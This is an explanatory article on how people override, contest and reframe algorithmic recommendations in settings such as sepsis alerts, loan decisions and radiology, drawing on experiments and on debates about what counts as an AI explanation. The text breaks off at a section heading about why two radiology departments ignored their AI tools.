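# How people contest and override algorithmic recommendations

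## What it means to override or contest a recommendation

Many organisations now use algorithms to advise the people who make decisions. An algorithm may give a judge a risk score, send a nurse an alert, rank loan applicants or, in a chatbot, write an answer to a question. In most of these settings, the person is still allowed to decide otherwise. Psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers study how often people reject the advice, whether they are right to, and what someone affected by a decision can do about it.

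Overriding a recommendation can involve refusing a colleague's instructions, as it did in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's electronic system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol called for intravenous fluids after such a flag, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, the nurse at the bedside, to start them. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were not working well enough and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives Hart's account; the hospital said it could not comment on the case.

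This case involves overriding, contesting and reframing. Withholding the fluids was an *override*, a decision against the recommendation by someone with the authority to make it. Hart's refusal began the override and the physician's order settled it. Hart's argument with the charge nurse was a case of *contesting*, which means challenging an output or a decision as wrong in order to get it changed. Either can happen without the other, since people can contest without the power to override and can override without telling anyone. The physician also *reframed* the problem. Under the flag and protocol, the question was whether the patient showed signs of sepsis and so needed fluids fast. The physician instead considered how to raise her blood pressure without overloading her with fluid. Hart's objection didn't depend on the patient being free of sepsis, so the flag may have been accurate.

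Reframing matters most where an algorithm predicts something measurable in place of what people care about. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of health costs standing in for health needs. A hospital could find that such a score accurately predicts next year's bills and still be ranking patients by cost instead of need. Sometimes people dispute the rule rather than the facts. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes between attacking a decision-maker's beliefs and attacking its norms. A student accused of using AI in an exam may attack the beliefs by denying it, or the norms by arguing that using AI deserves no penalty.

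The woman on the stretcher, who took no part in the argument, was the *decision subject*, the person whom the decision concerns. The nurses and the physician were users of the advice. European law gives users and decision subjects different powers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that the people overseeing high-risk systems can disregard and override outputs. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) notes that Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives decision subjects a right to contest an automated decision and to have a human intervene. The subject usually starts from the weaker position, and the responses to a policy discussion paper analysed in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) emphasised this difference in power.

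Contesting also differs from what the literature calls recourse, in which a person accepts a decision and tries to change the next one. A rejected job applicant might learn, for example, that one more internship would have secured an interview, and look for one. An applicant who contests the rejection wants that decision reopened. Huang and Grote therefore define contestability by the information a person would need to demand a review. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than it takes to win one.

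### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no recommendation can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each occurred in an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria. Participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high while a language model's verdict was on the screen. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right in 75% of them. The table shows the share of all 3,840 decisions that had each outcome.

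| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Right decision: 54.2% | Wrong decision, good advice lost: 20.8% |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Wrong decision, error passes through: 15.3% | Right decision, a correct override: 9.7% |

Participants overrode the model in 30.5% of decisions, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they decided well. At that rate, their accuracy could have ranged from 44.5%, if they had overridden only correct recommendations, to 94.5%, if they had overridden every incorrect one. Their actual accuracy was 63.9%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a hypothetical example with a wider range. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

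The rate at which people follow advice is also flawed because it counts people who would have given the same answer without the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases in which the person's own judgement differs from the AI's. This requires recording the person's judgement before they see the advice. Mishra and colleagues did not do this, so their table mixes people who changed their minds because of the advice with people who already agreed with it.

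Final accuracy can also mislead researchers who want to measure appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw only the model's verdict were right 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation, were right 66.9% of the time, but they correctly overrode the model in only 8.9% of decisions, compared with 10.9% in the first group. They were more accurate because they followed the model more often, and it was right three times in four. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

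### When overrides improve on the algorithm

Suppose an algorithm gives yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and is right in 850, so a person who always follows it is also right in 850. If a person instead overrides 200 recommendations at random, on average 15% of those, or 30, will have been wrong. Overriding them corrects the 30 but makes the other 170 wrong, which leaves 850 + 30 − 170 = 710 right. A person who overrides only 100 recommendations, 60 of which were wrong, is right in 850 + 60 − 40 = 870 cases, more than the algorithm alone.

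In general, let *n* be the number of overrides and *q* the share of them that hit errors. The person gains *nq* right answers and loses *n*(1 − *q*), a net change of *n*(2*q* − 1). This is positive only if *q* is greater than one half. **Overrides help only when more than half of them hit errors.**

That condition is harder to meet when the algorithm is more accurate, although accuracy does not appear in it. With 150 errors in 1,000 cases, a person has to pick errors more than three times as well as chance. If the algorithm gets 980 cases right, more than half of the overrides must still land on errors, but a blind choice does so only 2% of the time. Anyone who then overrides more than 40 cases will lower the total number of correct decisions, since there are only 20 errors to find. The participants who judged used cars hit errors with 32% of their overrides, compared with 25% for blind choice.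 They had some discernment but would have done better by never overriding. They were also laypeople working for a fixed fee, so the figure doesn't show what a professional would achieve.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors that raises this kind of worry about medicine. The essay cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human improved results where humans alone had beaten the AI, and worsened them where the AI alone had been better. Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of its authors have a stake in the matter, since one runs an AI health company and the other invests in that company and in OpenAI. The arithmetic also leaves more room for helpful human overrides than the essay's conclusion suggests. The person who raised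 850 to 870 might have scored far below 850 working alone, but still improved the result by objecting rarely and choosing well when to do so.

A good average can hide bad overrides. Suppose the person was confident in 50 of those 100 overrides, and 45 of them corrected errors. The person was doubtful about the other 50, and 15 of them corrected errors. Dropping the doubtful overrides would have brought the total to 890. The one-half test therefore applies to each kind of override a person makes, as well as to all of them together.

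Missed cases and false alarms are seldom equally bad, although the discussion so far has treated them as if they were. Suppose missing a sick patient does four times as much harm as a false alarm. A nurse who dismisses ten alarms, seven of them false, prevents seven false alarms and causes three misses. The number of correct decisions rises by four, but if a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the nurse has prevented 7 units and caused 12. Dismissing alarms reduces harm only if more than 80% of the dismissed alarms are false. When the algorithm finds nothing and the nurse acts anyway, acting reduces harm if more than 20% of those patients are sick. Each threshold is the harm of the mistake an override may create, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of the mistake it may correct.

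The same weighing goes into setting the probability above which the algorithm raises a flag. Freiesleben and colleagues call setting that threshold an ethical decision because it determines which errors the decision-maker will accept. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, a sensible threshold is 20%, and almost four in five alerts just above it will be false. A nurse who finds that most such alerts are false has therefore not shown that the threshold is wrong. But each disagreement is a burden, however it ends. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, point out that experts spend time and effort reconciling advice with their own contrary judgement, and warn that experts who have to do this too often may stop paying attention to the advice altogether.

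Two complications make the rule harder to apply to real cases. When there are more than two options, a person can rightly reject the advice and then choose another wrong answer. If people find the right alternative only half the time, two-thirds of their overrides must reject wrong advice for overriding to fix as many errors as it introduces. And outside an experiment, the right answer may be unknown. Because the woman in Henderson never received the fluids, nobody can know whether they would have reached her lungs.

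### Why people follow bad advice and reject good advice

*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Following wrong advice with no way to check it doesn't count. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested cadets at West Point and young, university-educated members of the public. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of wings and tail, received advice, and could then change their answers. The study counted automation bias only in rounds where participants could check the picture against a guide. The public sample followed wrong advice in 9% of those rounds. Such cases are errors of commission. Errors of omission occur when people fail to act because no alert came.

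Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside them. The experts abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

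The extent of the bias is less settled than its fame implies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. Lack of motive to check may therefore explain a good part of the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also attributes it to a belief that the system's judgement is superior to one's own.

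*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing: rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues on people who avoided algorithms after seeing them err. A follow-up found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly, according to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026). People excuse a mistake less readily in an algorithm than in a human, which is one proposed cause of the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) adds another, the belief that algorithms ignore individual circumstances. According to the *JAMA* essay, about 75% of studies on the topic find aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. But *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also describes *algorithm appreciation*, in which people follow identical advice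 more willingly when it comes from an algorithm.

One rejection of good advice does not establish aversion. Kahn and colleagues count every such rejection as aversion, which is convenient but looser than the definition, because the definition compares the algorithm's accuracy with the person's own. Even when the algorithm is more accurate on average, the person can be more accurate in a particular case, because people often have *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how patients walk and how they answer questions. The child-protection agency in *Better Together?* (2025) deliberately gave its algorithm only a family's history and left the current concerns to its workers.

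People with private information can be right to override an algorithm even if it made the best possible use of its inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and dated drafts. The software's estimate may be sound for the group of students whose recorded data match hers and still be wrong about her. For this reason, *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that algorithms point out the relevant facts instead of recommending a final action, so that people can combine those facts with what they know.

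People who have such knowledge do not always weigh it well. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. A stubborn expert and a well-informed one may also look the same from outside, since both override with confidence. An observer could tell them apart by how often the algorithm was wrong when they overrode it. People also sometimes comply with recommendations they disagree with. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that a nurse at UC Davis Medical Center was certain that a sepsis alert was wrong but drew the patient's blood anyway, because an override needed a physician's approval.

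### Two kinds of machine explanation

Designers often attach an explanation to a recommendation to help people judge it. One common kind shows which inputs most affected the output. A widely used method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of a case, such as a loan application, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. A large positive weight on income means that, for applications close to this one, more income raised the score. The sum only approximates the model. If it fits badly, the explanation is not *faithful*, meaning that it does not correctly show what caused the output.

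The other kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A program finds this explanation by searching for an altered application that flips the result while staying as close as possible to the original. Nobody needs to look inside the model, and laypeople can easily understand the explanation. But many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience and would also have been hired if he were white. A program that reports the smallest change may mention only the experience. Kenji needs the explanation about race to contest the decision, and an employer has little reason to volunteer it.

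Both kinds of explanation describe the model's behaviour, but a person deciding whether to override needs to know about the case. Suppose the weights show that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the applicant is right to find this odd, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere among similar applications. The decision on this one may still be right. They argue that better grounds for reversal are a mistake in the recorded data, a neglected fact that outweighs the rest, or the discovery that equally good models disagree about the applicant. An explanation can still help someone find the neglected fact. For example, a nurse who can see that an alert was based only on blood pressure and temperature knows that it did not take the patient's kidney function into account.

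## Is explanation a property of the model or something people do together?

A display may correctly show a nurse that blood pressure and temperature triggered an alert but leave the nurse wondering why the alert came now. Researchers disagree about whether such a display is an explanation. Some say it is, as long as it correctly reports what caused the output. Others say nothing has been explained until a particular person understands, which usually takes some back and forth. The answer affects whether an organisation should help its staff override well by giving them more accurate reports about the model or more chances to ask questions.

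### Explanation as a true report

On the view that explanation is a property of the model, an explanation is true or false regardless of who hears it. Suppose a bank's model marks down applicants from one district, and the bank tells a rejected applicant that his income was too low. He may find this clear and convincing, but it is still false, and if he believes it he will not contest the real reason for the decision.

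Researchers can check such explanations without asking for anyone's opinion. If an explanation names one region of an image as decisive, they can mask that region and see whether the output changes. They can also remove parts of the model and measure the effect. *Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) describes these methods but rejects the view behind them.

Some methods are even meant to give a single right answer. SHAP, one of the most popular, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. For example, a sepsis score that uses only blood pressure and temperature might be 60 for one patient and 10 for an average patient. Giving the average patient only the first patient's low blood pressure would raise the score from 10 to 30, and giving them only the first patient's fever would raise it to 20. Blood pressure therefore adds 20 points if it changes first and 40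 if it changes second, an average of 30. Temperature adds 10 or 30, an average of 20. The two shares add up to the 50-point difference between the patients, and no other division satisfies a short list of conditions for sharing credit fairly.

The result depends on someone's choice of the average patient as the comparison, although it looks like a fact about the model alone. A different comparison would have given a different result.

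### Explanation as a conversation

Whether explanation is a property of the model or something people do together is a central question in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018). The survey draws on more than 250 social science publications about how people explain things to each other, and finds that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. Miller complained that most work on explainable AI relied instead on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

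Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the thing that didn't happen the *foil*. Suppose the patient's blood pressure was already low yesterday, when her temperature was normal and she scored 30. If a nurse asks why the alert came today and not yesterday, the answer is that the fever accounts for the whole rise in the score. But blood pressure mattered more than the fever if the nurse is comparing her with the average patient. Both answers describe the model correctly, so the model alone can't determine which one the nurse needs.

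Explanations are also selected. People rarely want every cause of an event, since there could be thousands, and they pick one or two in ways shaped by various biases. They also prefer causes to statistics, so hearing that most patients with similar readings had sepsis does not satisfy someone who wants to know why, unless it comes with a causal explanation. Finally, explanation is a social interaction in which the explainer passes on knowledge and fits it to what the listener already seems to believe.

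All of this is compatible with requiring explanations to be true, and Miller says that truth still matters. A defender of the first view could accept that people select from the causes of an output but insist that they select true ones.

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) depart further from the first view in *Explanation as a social practice*. They argue that the explainer and the *explainee*, the person who wants to understand, build the explanation jointly. They object to calling an explanation complete once it accurately describes a system's internals, because this takes little account of the person receiving it. Nor do they think it is enough to adapt the text to that person's preferences. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes the two activities involved. In *monitoring*, the partners check each other's understanding,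 for instance with questions that expose a gap. In *scaffolding*, the explainer gives more or less help depending on what the check revealed. The partners may also change what they are trying to explain along the way. Katharina Rohlfing told Nienhaus (2025), in *Developing explanations together*, that current explainable AI is fundamentally flawed because it treats explanation as a one-way street.

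People do explain things together. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) analysed 65 conversations from a video series in which experts explain a topic to a child, a teenager, two students and a colleague. The listeners took 760 of the 1,550 turns, although their turns were about half as long as the experts'. Before explaining blockchain to a five-year-old, one expert tested what the child already knew and listened to the child's explanation. The annotators labelled what each speaker did in each turn but not what the listeners learned, so the data don't show that two-way explaining works better than a good lecture.

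The view that explanation is something people do together is attractive for contesting because a person can steer the explanation towards the disputed point. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, a summary of the second phase of Rohlfing's research centre, lists the right to contest an AI output among the purposes of explanation, and adds that explanations can serve these purposes only if they are relevant. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might ask whether his address counted, but a fixed list of the three most important inputs might not mention it.

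### A critique that draws on Karen Barad

A more radical version of the social view holds that the explanation was never in the model. *Clarity in Complexity* (Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe, 2025) reviewed 114 papers and concluded that explainability emerges as users and systems interact and is not inherent to AI models. Morreale and colleagues ground this idea in Karen Barad's philosophy of *agential realism*. Barad starts from quantum physics, where the pattern that particles leave on a screen depends on whether the experimenter measures their path. Barad argues that the observer, the instrument and the observed thing become separate only through the act of observing.

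Applied to AI, this casts doubt on the common assumptions that the explanation already exists inside the model, that researchers can get at it, and that their tools leave it unchanged. Morreale and colleagues write each reading of a model as D(M, A, H, C), a joint product of the model M, the interpretive apparatus A, the human H and the context C. An explanation emerges when someone compares several readings, and the process also changes that person. The notation is only a sketch, because D has no definition that would allow calculation.

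Morreale and colleagues' most concrete evidence comes from a study of a language model's internal features, patterns of activity that researchers try to match with concepts. The researchers had grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan", but some responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. Morreale and colleagues also cite a finding that one method can produce several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Following the philosopher Beatrice Fazi, they suggest that human and machine concepts may have no common measure, in which case nobody could translate what they found inside the model into human terms.

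The example of the label works against the conclusion. Anyone who calls the label a poor one is judging it against what the features respond to, and the features responded to air conditioners before anybody labelled them. Likewise, incompatible explanations could show that a method is unreliable without showing that there is no fact to find. The critique is still right that somebody always chooses the question, the tool and the comparison, and is responsible for what these leave out. Morreale and colleagues imagine an interface for a music generator in which users swap "sacred" for "religious" in a prompt, vary the training catalogue and compare the songs. Users might discover that organs and choirs appear only when the catalogue includes music from one region. Few standard explanations would lead someone to ask about the catalogue's effect, but once a user asks, the model's behaviour determines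 the answer. The interface is speculative, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps.

### Weick's seven properties of sensemaking

The nurse and the music listener are both trying to fit something unexpected into an account they can act on. The organisational theorist Karl Weick called this *sensemaking*. People bring a *frame* to a situation, meaning expectations that guide what they notice and how they interpret it. When something doesn't fit the frame, they look for a story that accounts for it, usually with other people's help. Weick described seven properties of this process, and *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) derives a claim about AI explanations from each.

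| Property | Weick's theory | Claim by Kaur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People interpret events in ways that protect their self-image | Given several explanations, people adopt the one that suits their self-image |
| Social | A real or imagined audience shapes people's conclusions | The same explanation works differently in different social settings |
| Retrospective | People find meaning by looking back at what happened | Seeing an explanation before reflecting on the output harms understanding |
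| Enactive | People help to create the situations they have to interpret | The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand |
| Ongoing | Sensemaking never stops, and interruptions stir emotions | The emotion caused by an interruption changes what people understand |
| Extracted cues | People build a whole picture from a few details | Highlighting different details leads to different understandings |
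| Plausibility over accuracy | People need a story good enough to act on | Once people have a plausible explanation, they stop looking for the accurate one |

The cases illustrate the proposed claims but do not test them. In one imagined case, a social network's model removes a doctor's posts about the rare side effects of a vaccine. The doctor sees several possible reasons and settles on the posts' graphic content, which preserves the doctor's image as a responsible source of information. Police work illustrates the enactive property. Officers who patrol where a model sends them make arrests there, and these arrests then count as evidence that the model was right.

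A case from Thailand supports the view that explanation is something people do together. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease ran into trouble there, where many clinics had no dedicated room for taking the photographs and patients could not easily travel to a specialist on the day of a referral. The staff would have learned nothing about the travel problem from an explanation of how the model read a photograph.

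Weick ranked plausibility above accuracy because people face more information than they can absorb and often have to act before they can find out whether they are right. A rough story lets them start, and the results may then correct it. Kaur and colleagues show how relying on a plausible story can go wrong. They imagine a radiologist using an AI to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Earlier research had found that such models relied partly on marks that reflected how the X-ray was taken, which happened to differ between infected and healthy patients. In the example, a map of the areas that influenced the model highlights parts of the lungs and also the edges of the image. The radiologist may see the lungs and be satisfied. A more careful radiologist notices the edges too, but supposes that the patient coughed and moved, which would fit the diagnosis.

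To prevent this, Kaur and colleagues suggest that the radiologist think about the X-ray before seeing the map. They also suggest that a system could show similar cases with different diagnoses, and that each member of a care team should review a diagnosis alone before the team discusses it.

They also claim that sensemaking includes interpretability, the study of how to make models understandable. Their own example counts against this. The story about the cough is a mistake only because the model actually used the marks, and researchers discovered that by studying the model. But the example is also awkward for the first view, because the map was accurate and the radiologist still drew the wrong conclusion from it.

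### When a plausible explanation is false

The main objection to the social view is that if an explanation succeeds whenever it satisfies a person, a false one can succeed. Research on fake product reviews shows how this can happen. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. The interviewees looked for details of real experience, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers then had a language model write explanations around such cues, and 166 people compared these with a display that highlighted the words most important to the classifier. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

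The sixth measure was mental effort, so none of the six tested whether an explanation was faithful to the classifier. This is a concern because, according to the study, real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to readers. If the classifier depends on those patterns, people would probably still prefer an explanation about believable emotion, even though it describes how people judge reviews rather than how the classifier does.

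Supporters of the social view can reject satisfaction as the test of an explanation. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), which also treats explaining as joint construction, assumes that understanding something through an explanation means knowing something. Nobody can know what is false, so by this definition the users of a false explanation only feel that they understand. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* similarly separates subjective from objective understanding. This distinction answers the objection, but it also means that people can't tell from the conversation alone whether an explanation has succeeded, so someone has to compare the explanation with the model.

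A common compromise treats faithfulness and usefulness as separate requirements. An explanation must be true of the model, and the listener's needs determine which true things it should include. This works well for the sepsis score, where both answers were true and the right one depended on what the nurse had asked. It also explains why telling Kenji, the rejected job applicant, only about his missing year of experience is wrong, because the statement is faithful but does not help him contest discrimination.

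It works less well where the two requirements conflict. To make a large model readable, researchers often replace parts of it with simpler approximations and discard the weaker connections. According to Morreale and colleagues, these researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the replacement uses the same mechanisms as the original, and that their methods do not reliably distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. Each simplification may therefore make an explanation easier to use but less true, by an amount that nobody can measure precisely.

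Faithfulness also matters more for some purposes than for others. Suppose a chatbot advises against giving a patient fluids and mentions her failing kidneys. If her kidneys are in fact failing, the doctor has a good reason to withhold the fluids, whether or not that fact influenced the chatbot's answer. But an applicant who suspects discrimination is disputing what caused the decision, so a true fact about his finances does not help him if the model used his address. The compromise is therefore sound advice for evaluating explanations, which should be tested against the model and separately for whether they help people decide better, but it does not guarantee that one explanation can pass both tests.

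### What people do when their own frame has failed

A preference for plausible stories may do most harm when people have just lost confidence in their own judgement. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) studied this situation in three experiments with number puzzles. The first two puzzles were easy and taught participants to expect series that always increase, which became their frame. The same reasoning solved the third, but the researchers told some participants that their answer was wrong. The fourth puzzle showed 4, 12, a gap, 28 and another gap. Adding 8 each time gives 20 and 36 for the gaps.

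An AI suggested 40 and 36 instead, which made the series rise, fall and rise again. Participants learned that the AI had been right in 70% of earlier tests, but they received no reason for its answer. The numbers follow a pattern, since 40 is both 4 + 36 and 12 + 28, but nobody in the first experiment's control group found this solution unaided.

In the first experiment, 193 employed people with at least a bachelor's degree took part online. The researchers varied the feedback on the third puzzle and whether an AI suggestion was available on the fourth. The suggestion increased the average time on the fourth puzzle from 69 to 110 seconds, and negative feedback increased it from 66 to 108. The researchers had expected each to strengthen the other's effect on time, but found no sign of this.

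Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion, 27 accepted it. Negative feedback roughly tripled the odds of accepting, but the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.1). People whose frame was intact had 5.5 times the odds of dismissing the suggestion without seriously trying to understand it. The analysis left out 39 people who chose not to look at the suggestion, so it gives little evidence about those most determined to work alone.

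The second experiment aimed to reveal the reasoning behind these choices. Fifty management students thought aloud while solving the same puzzles. All of them saw the suggestion, and half received negative feedback first. The table shows how people reacted in both experiments. In the first, those who rejected the suggestion reported whether they had tried to understand it, while in the second the researchers judged this from the recordings.

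| Reaction to the suggestion | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected with little or no attempt to explain it | 31 | 12 |
| Rejected after trying to explain it | 35 | 27 |
| Accepted without finding an explanation | 24 | 6 |
| Accepted after finding an explanation | 3 | 5 |

Students who had received negative feedback spent 106 seconds on average trying to explain the AI's answer, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Seven of the 11 students who accepted the suggestion spent all their remaining time trying to justify it. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this *problematization pivoting*, in which a person stops trying to work out which numbers complete the series and starts trying to work out why the AI's numbers complete it. Five of the seven never found a reason and accepted the suggestion anyway. One of them said, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by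 looking at the solution."

Pivoting is nearly the opposite of reframing. The physician in Henderson replaced the sepsis protocol's question with a better one, while these students dropped a good question and asked one that let them assume the AI's answer was correct.

The third experiment tested whether a wrong suggestion would do damage. All 163 participants, again recruited online, received negative feedback and then saw one of three suggestions or none. An answer counted as correct if it fitted any possible pattern.

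| Suggestion for the two gaps | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 89.7% |
| 16 and 44, which fit the frame | 90% |
| 40 and 36, which break the frame but fit a pattern | 100% |
| 48 and 36, which fit no pattern | 65% |

The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Everyone in this experiment had received negative feedback, so it cannot show whether people with an intact frame would have resisted the suggestion better. The researchers also report that people accepted the wrong suggestion without an explanation more often than the one that fitted the frame, but this difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for participants' traits.

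Some of the acceptance may have been sensible. In the first and third experiments, the researchers announced that a correct answer without an explanation would earn only half the bonus. Someone who trusted the 70% figure could expect 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, of the bonus from copying the AI. Copying would pay for anyone who thought their own explained answer had less than a 35% chance of being right, and false feedback could have lowered some people's confidence that far. The students who never looked for another answer are harder to defend, because they had no time limit.

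Effort did not protect people, which is troubling for the social view. Those who pivoted worked hard to make sense of the output, as advocates of sensemaking would want, but much of that work went into defending an answer they could not explain. The researchers suspect that the effect would be stronger in hiring or investment, where it is easier to invent a story that fits. But participants worked alone with a tool they could not question. A colleague who monitored their understanding might have asked whether 20 and 36 would also work. The experiments do not show whether joint explanation would have helped, but they give a reason to begin it from the person's own question, because a conversation that begins with the AI's answer may lead both partners to look only for reasons to accept it.

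### What each position predicts about overrides

If explanation means accurately reporting how a model produced its output, people who read a faithful explanation should override the output more often when the explanation reveals a bad basis, such as a mark on an X-ray, and less often when the basis is sound. More faithful explanations should then increase the share of overrides that are correct, while unfaithful ones should help only by chance.

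If explanation is something people do together, the same report from the machine should lead to different overrides depending on who reads it, whether they have already judged the case, and whom they can ask. People should also be able to override the machine correctly without any explanation from it, when they can compare its output with their own evidence and each other's views. Studying radiologists whose AI gave no reasons is one way to test this.

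Sensemaking theory predicts that a plausible explanation will make people override less, whether the output is right or wrong. Experiments that vary the explanation can test this if researchers count overrides of correct and incorrect outputs separately. The puzzle experiments suggest that timing also matters. People who have just been wrong are likely to accept mistaken outputs, while people whose frame has held up are likely to reject unexpected outputs without examining them, even when those outputs are correct.

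## Radiologists who questioned an AI that gave no reasons

In 2019, radiologists at a teaching hospital in a large US city were using three AI tools that gave results without reasons. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how 40 of them dealt with this. The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing the chest, breast and pediatric imaging departments. They recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their thinking aloud to students.

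All three tools used neural networks and had done well in published tests. In every department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw. Yet only the chest radiologists, who were looking for lung cancer, regularly took the tool's results into account. Those in the other departments opened the results but mostly ignored them.

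### How the chest radiologists checked a flag

A CT scan of the chest is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. Radiologists search it for nodules, which are small, sometimes cancerous growths that appear as white circles. Blood vessels and bones can look the same, and one scan may contain hundreds of harmless circles. To tell them apart, a radiologist scrolls through the neighbouring slices. A vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule disappears abruptly.

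After this search, the radiologist clicked an icon and the tool circled the places it had classified as nodules. It sometimes left out a nodule that the radiologist had found, but more often it marked places that the radiologist had not. Lebovitz and colleagues call what happened next *AI interrogation practices*, meaning the ways in which experts relate a tool's claims to their own. Nobody could put a question to the tool, so the radiologists went back to the scan:

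1. They zoomed in on the marked place.
2. They scrolled backwards and forwards to see how the spot changed between slices.
3. They adjusted the contrast to judge its size, shape and density.
4. They looked at the patient's earlier scans, if there were any, to see whether it had grown.
5. They then rejected the mark, accepted it, or combined it with their own view into a new one.

One radiologist, whom the researchers call Dr. T, had finished his analysis when the tool marked three possible nodules that he had not flagged. He was puzzled and examined each of them. He rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. If he had relied on a general level of trust in the tool, he would have treated all three marks alike.

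Another radiologist, Dr. F, rejected two unexpected marks after recognising them as parts of bones that can look like nodules. The tool gave no explanation, but he worked out a likely reason for its mistake.

The chest radiologists started from the AI's answer, as did the students in di Prisco and Dello Russo's puzzle experiments who spent their time trying to justify it. But the radiologists had already searched the scan themselves, and they could see from the slices that a mark was wrong.

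They also came to depend on the tool. When it failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged a technician, called when she got no reply, and worked on another case while she waited. After learning of a technical fault, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool. She explained that it occasionally found something real that she had missed.

### Why the other two departments ignored the results

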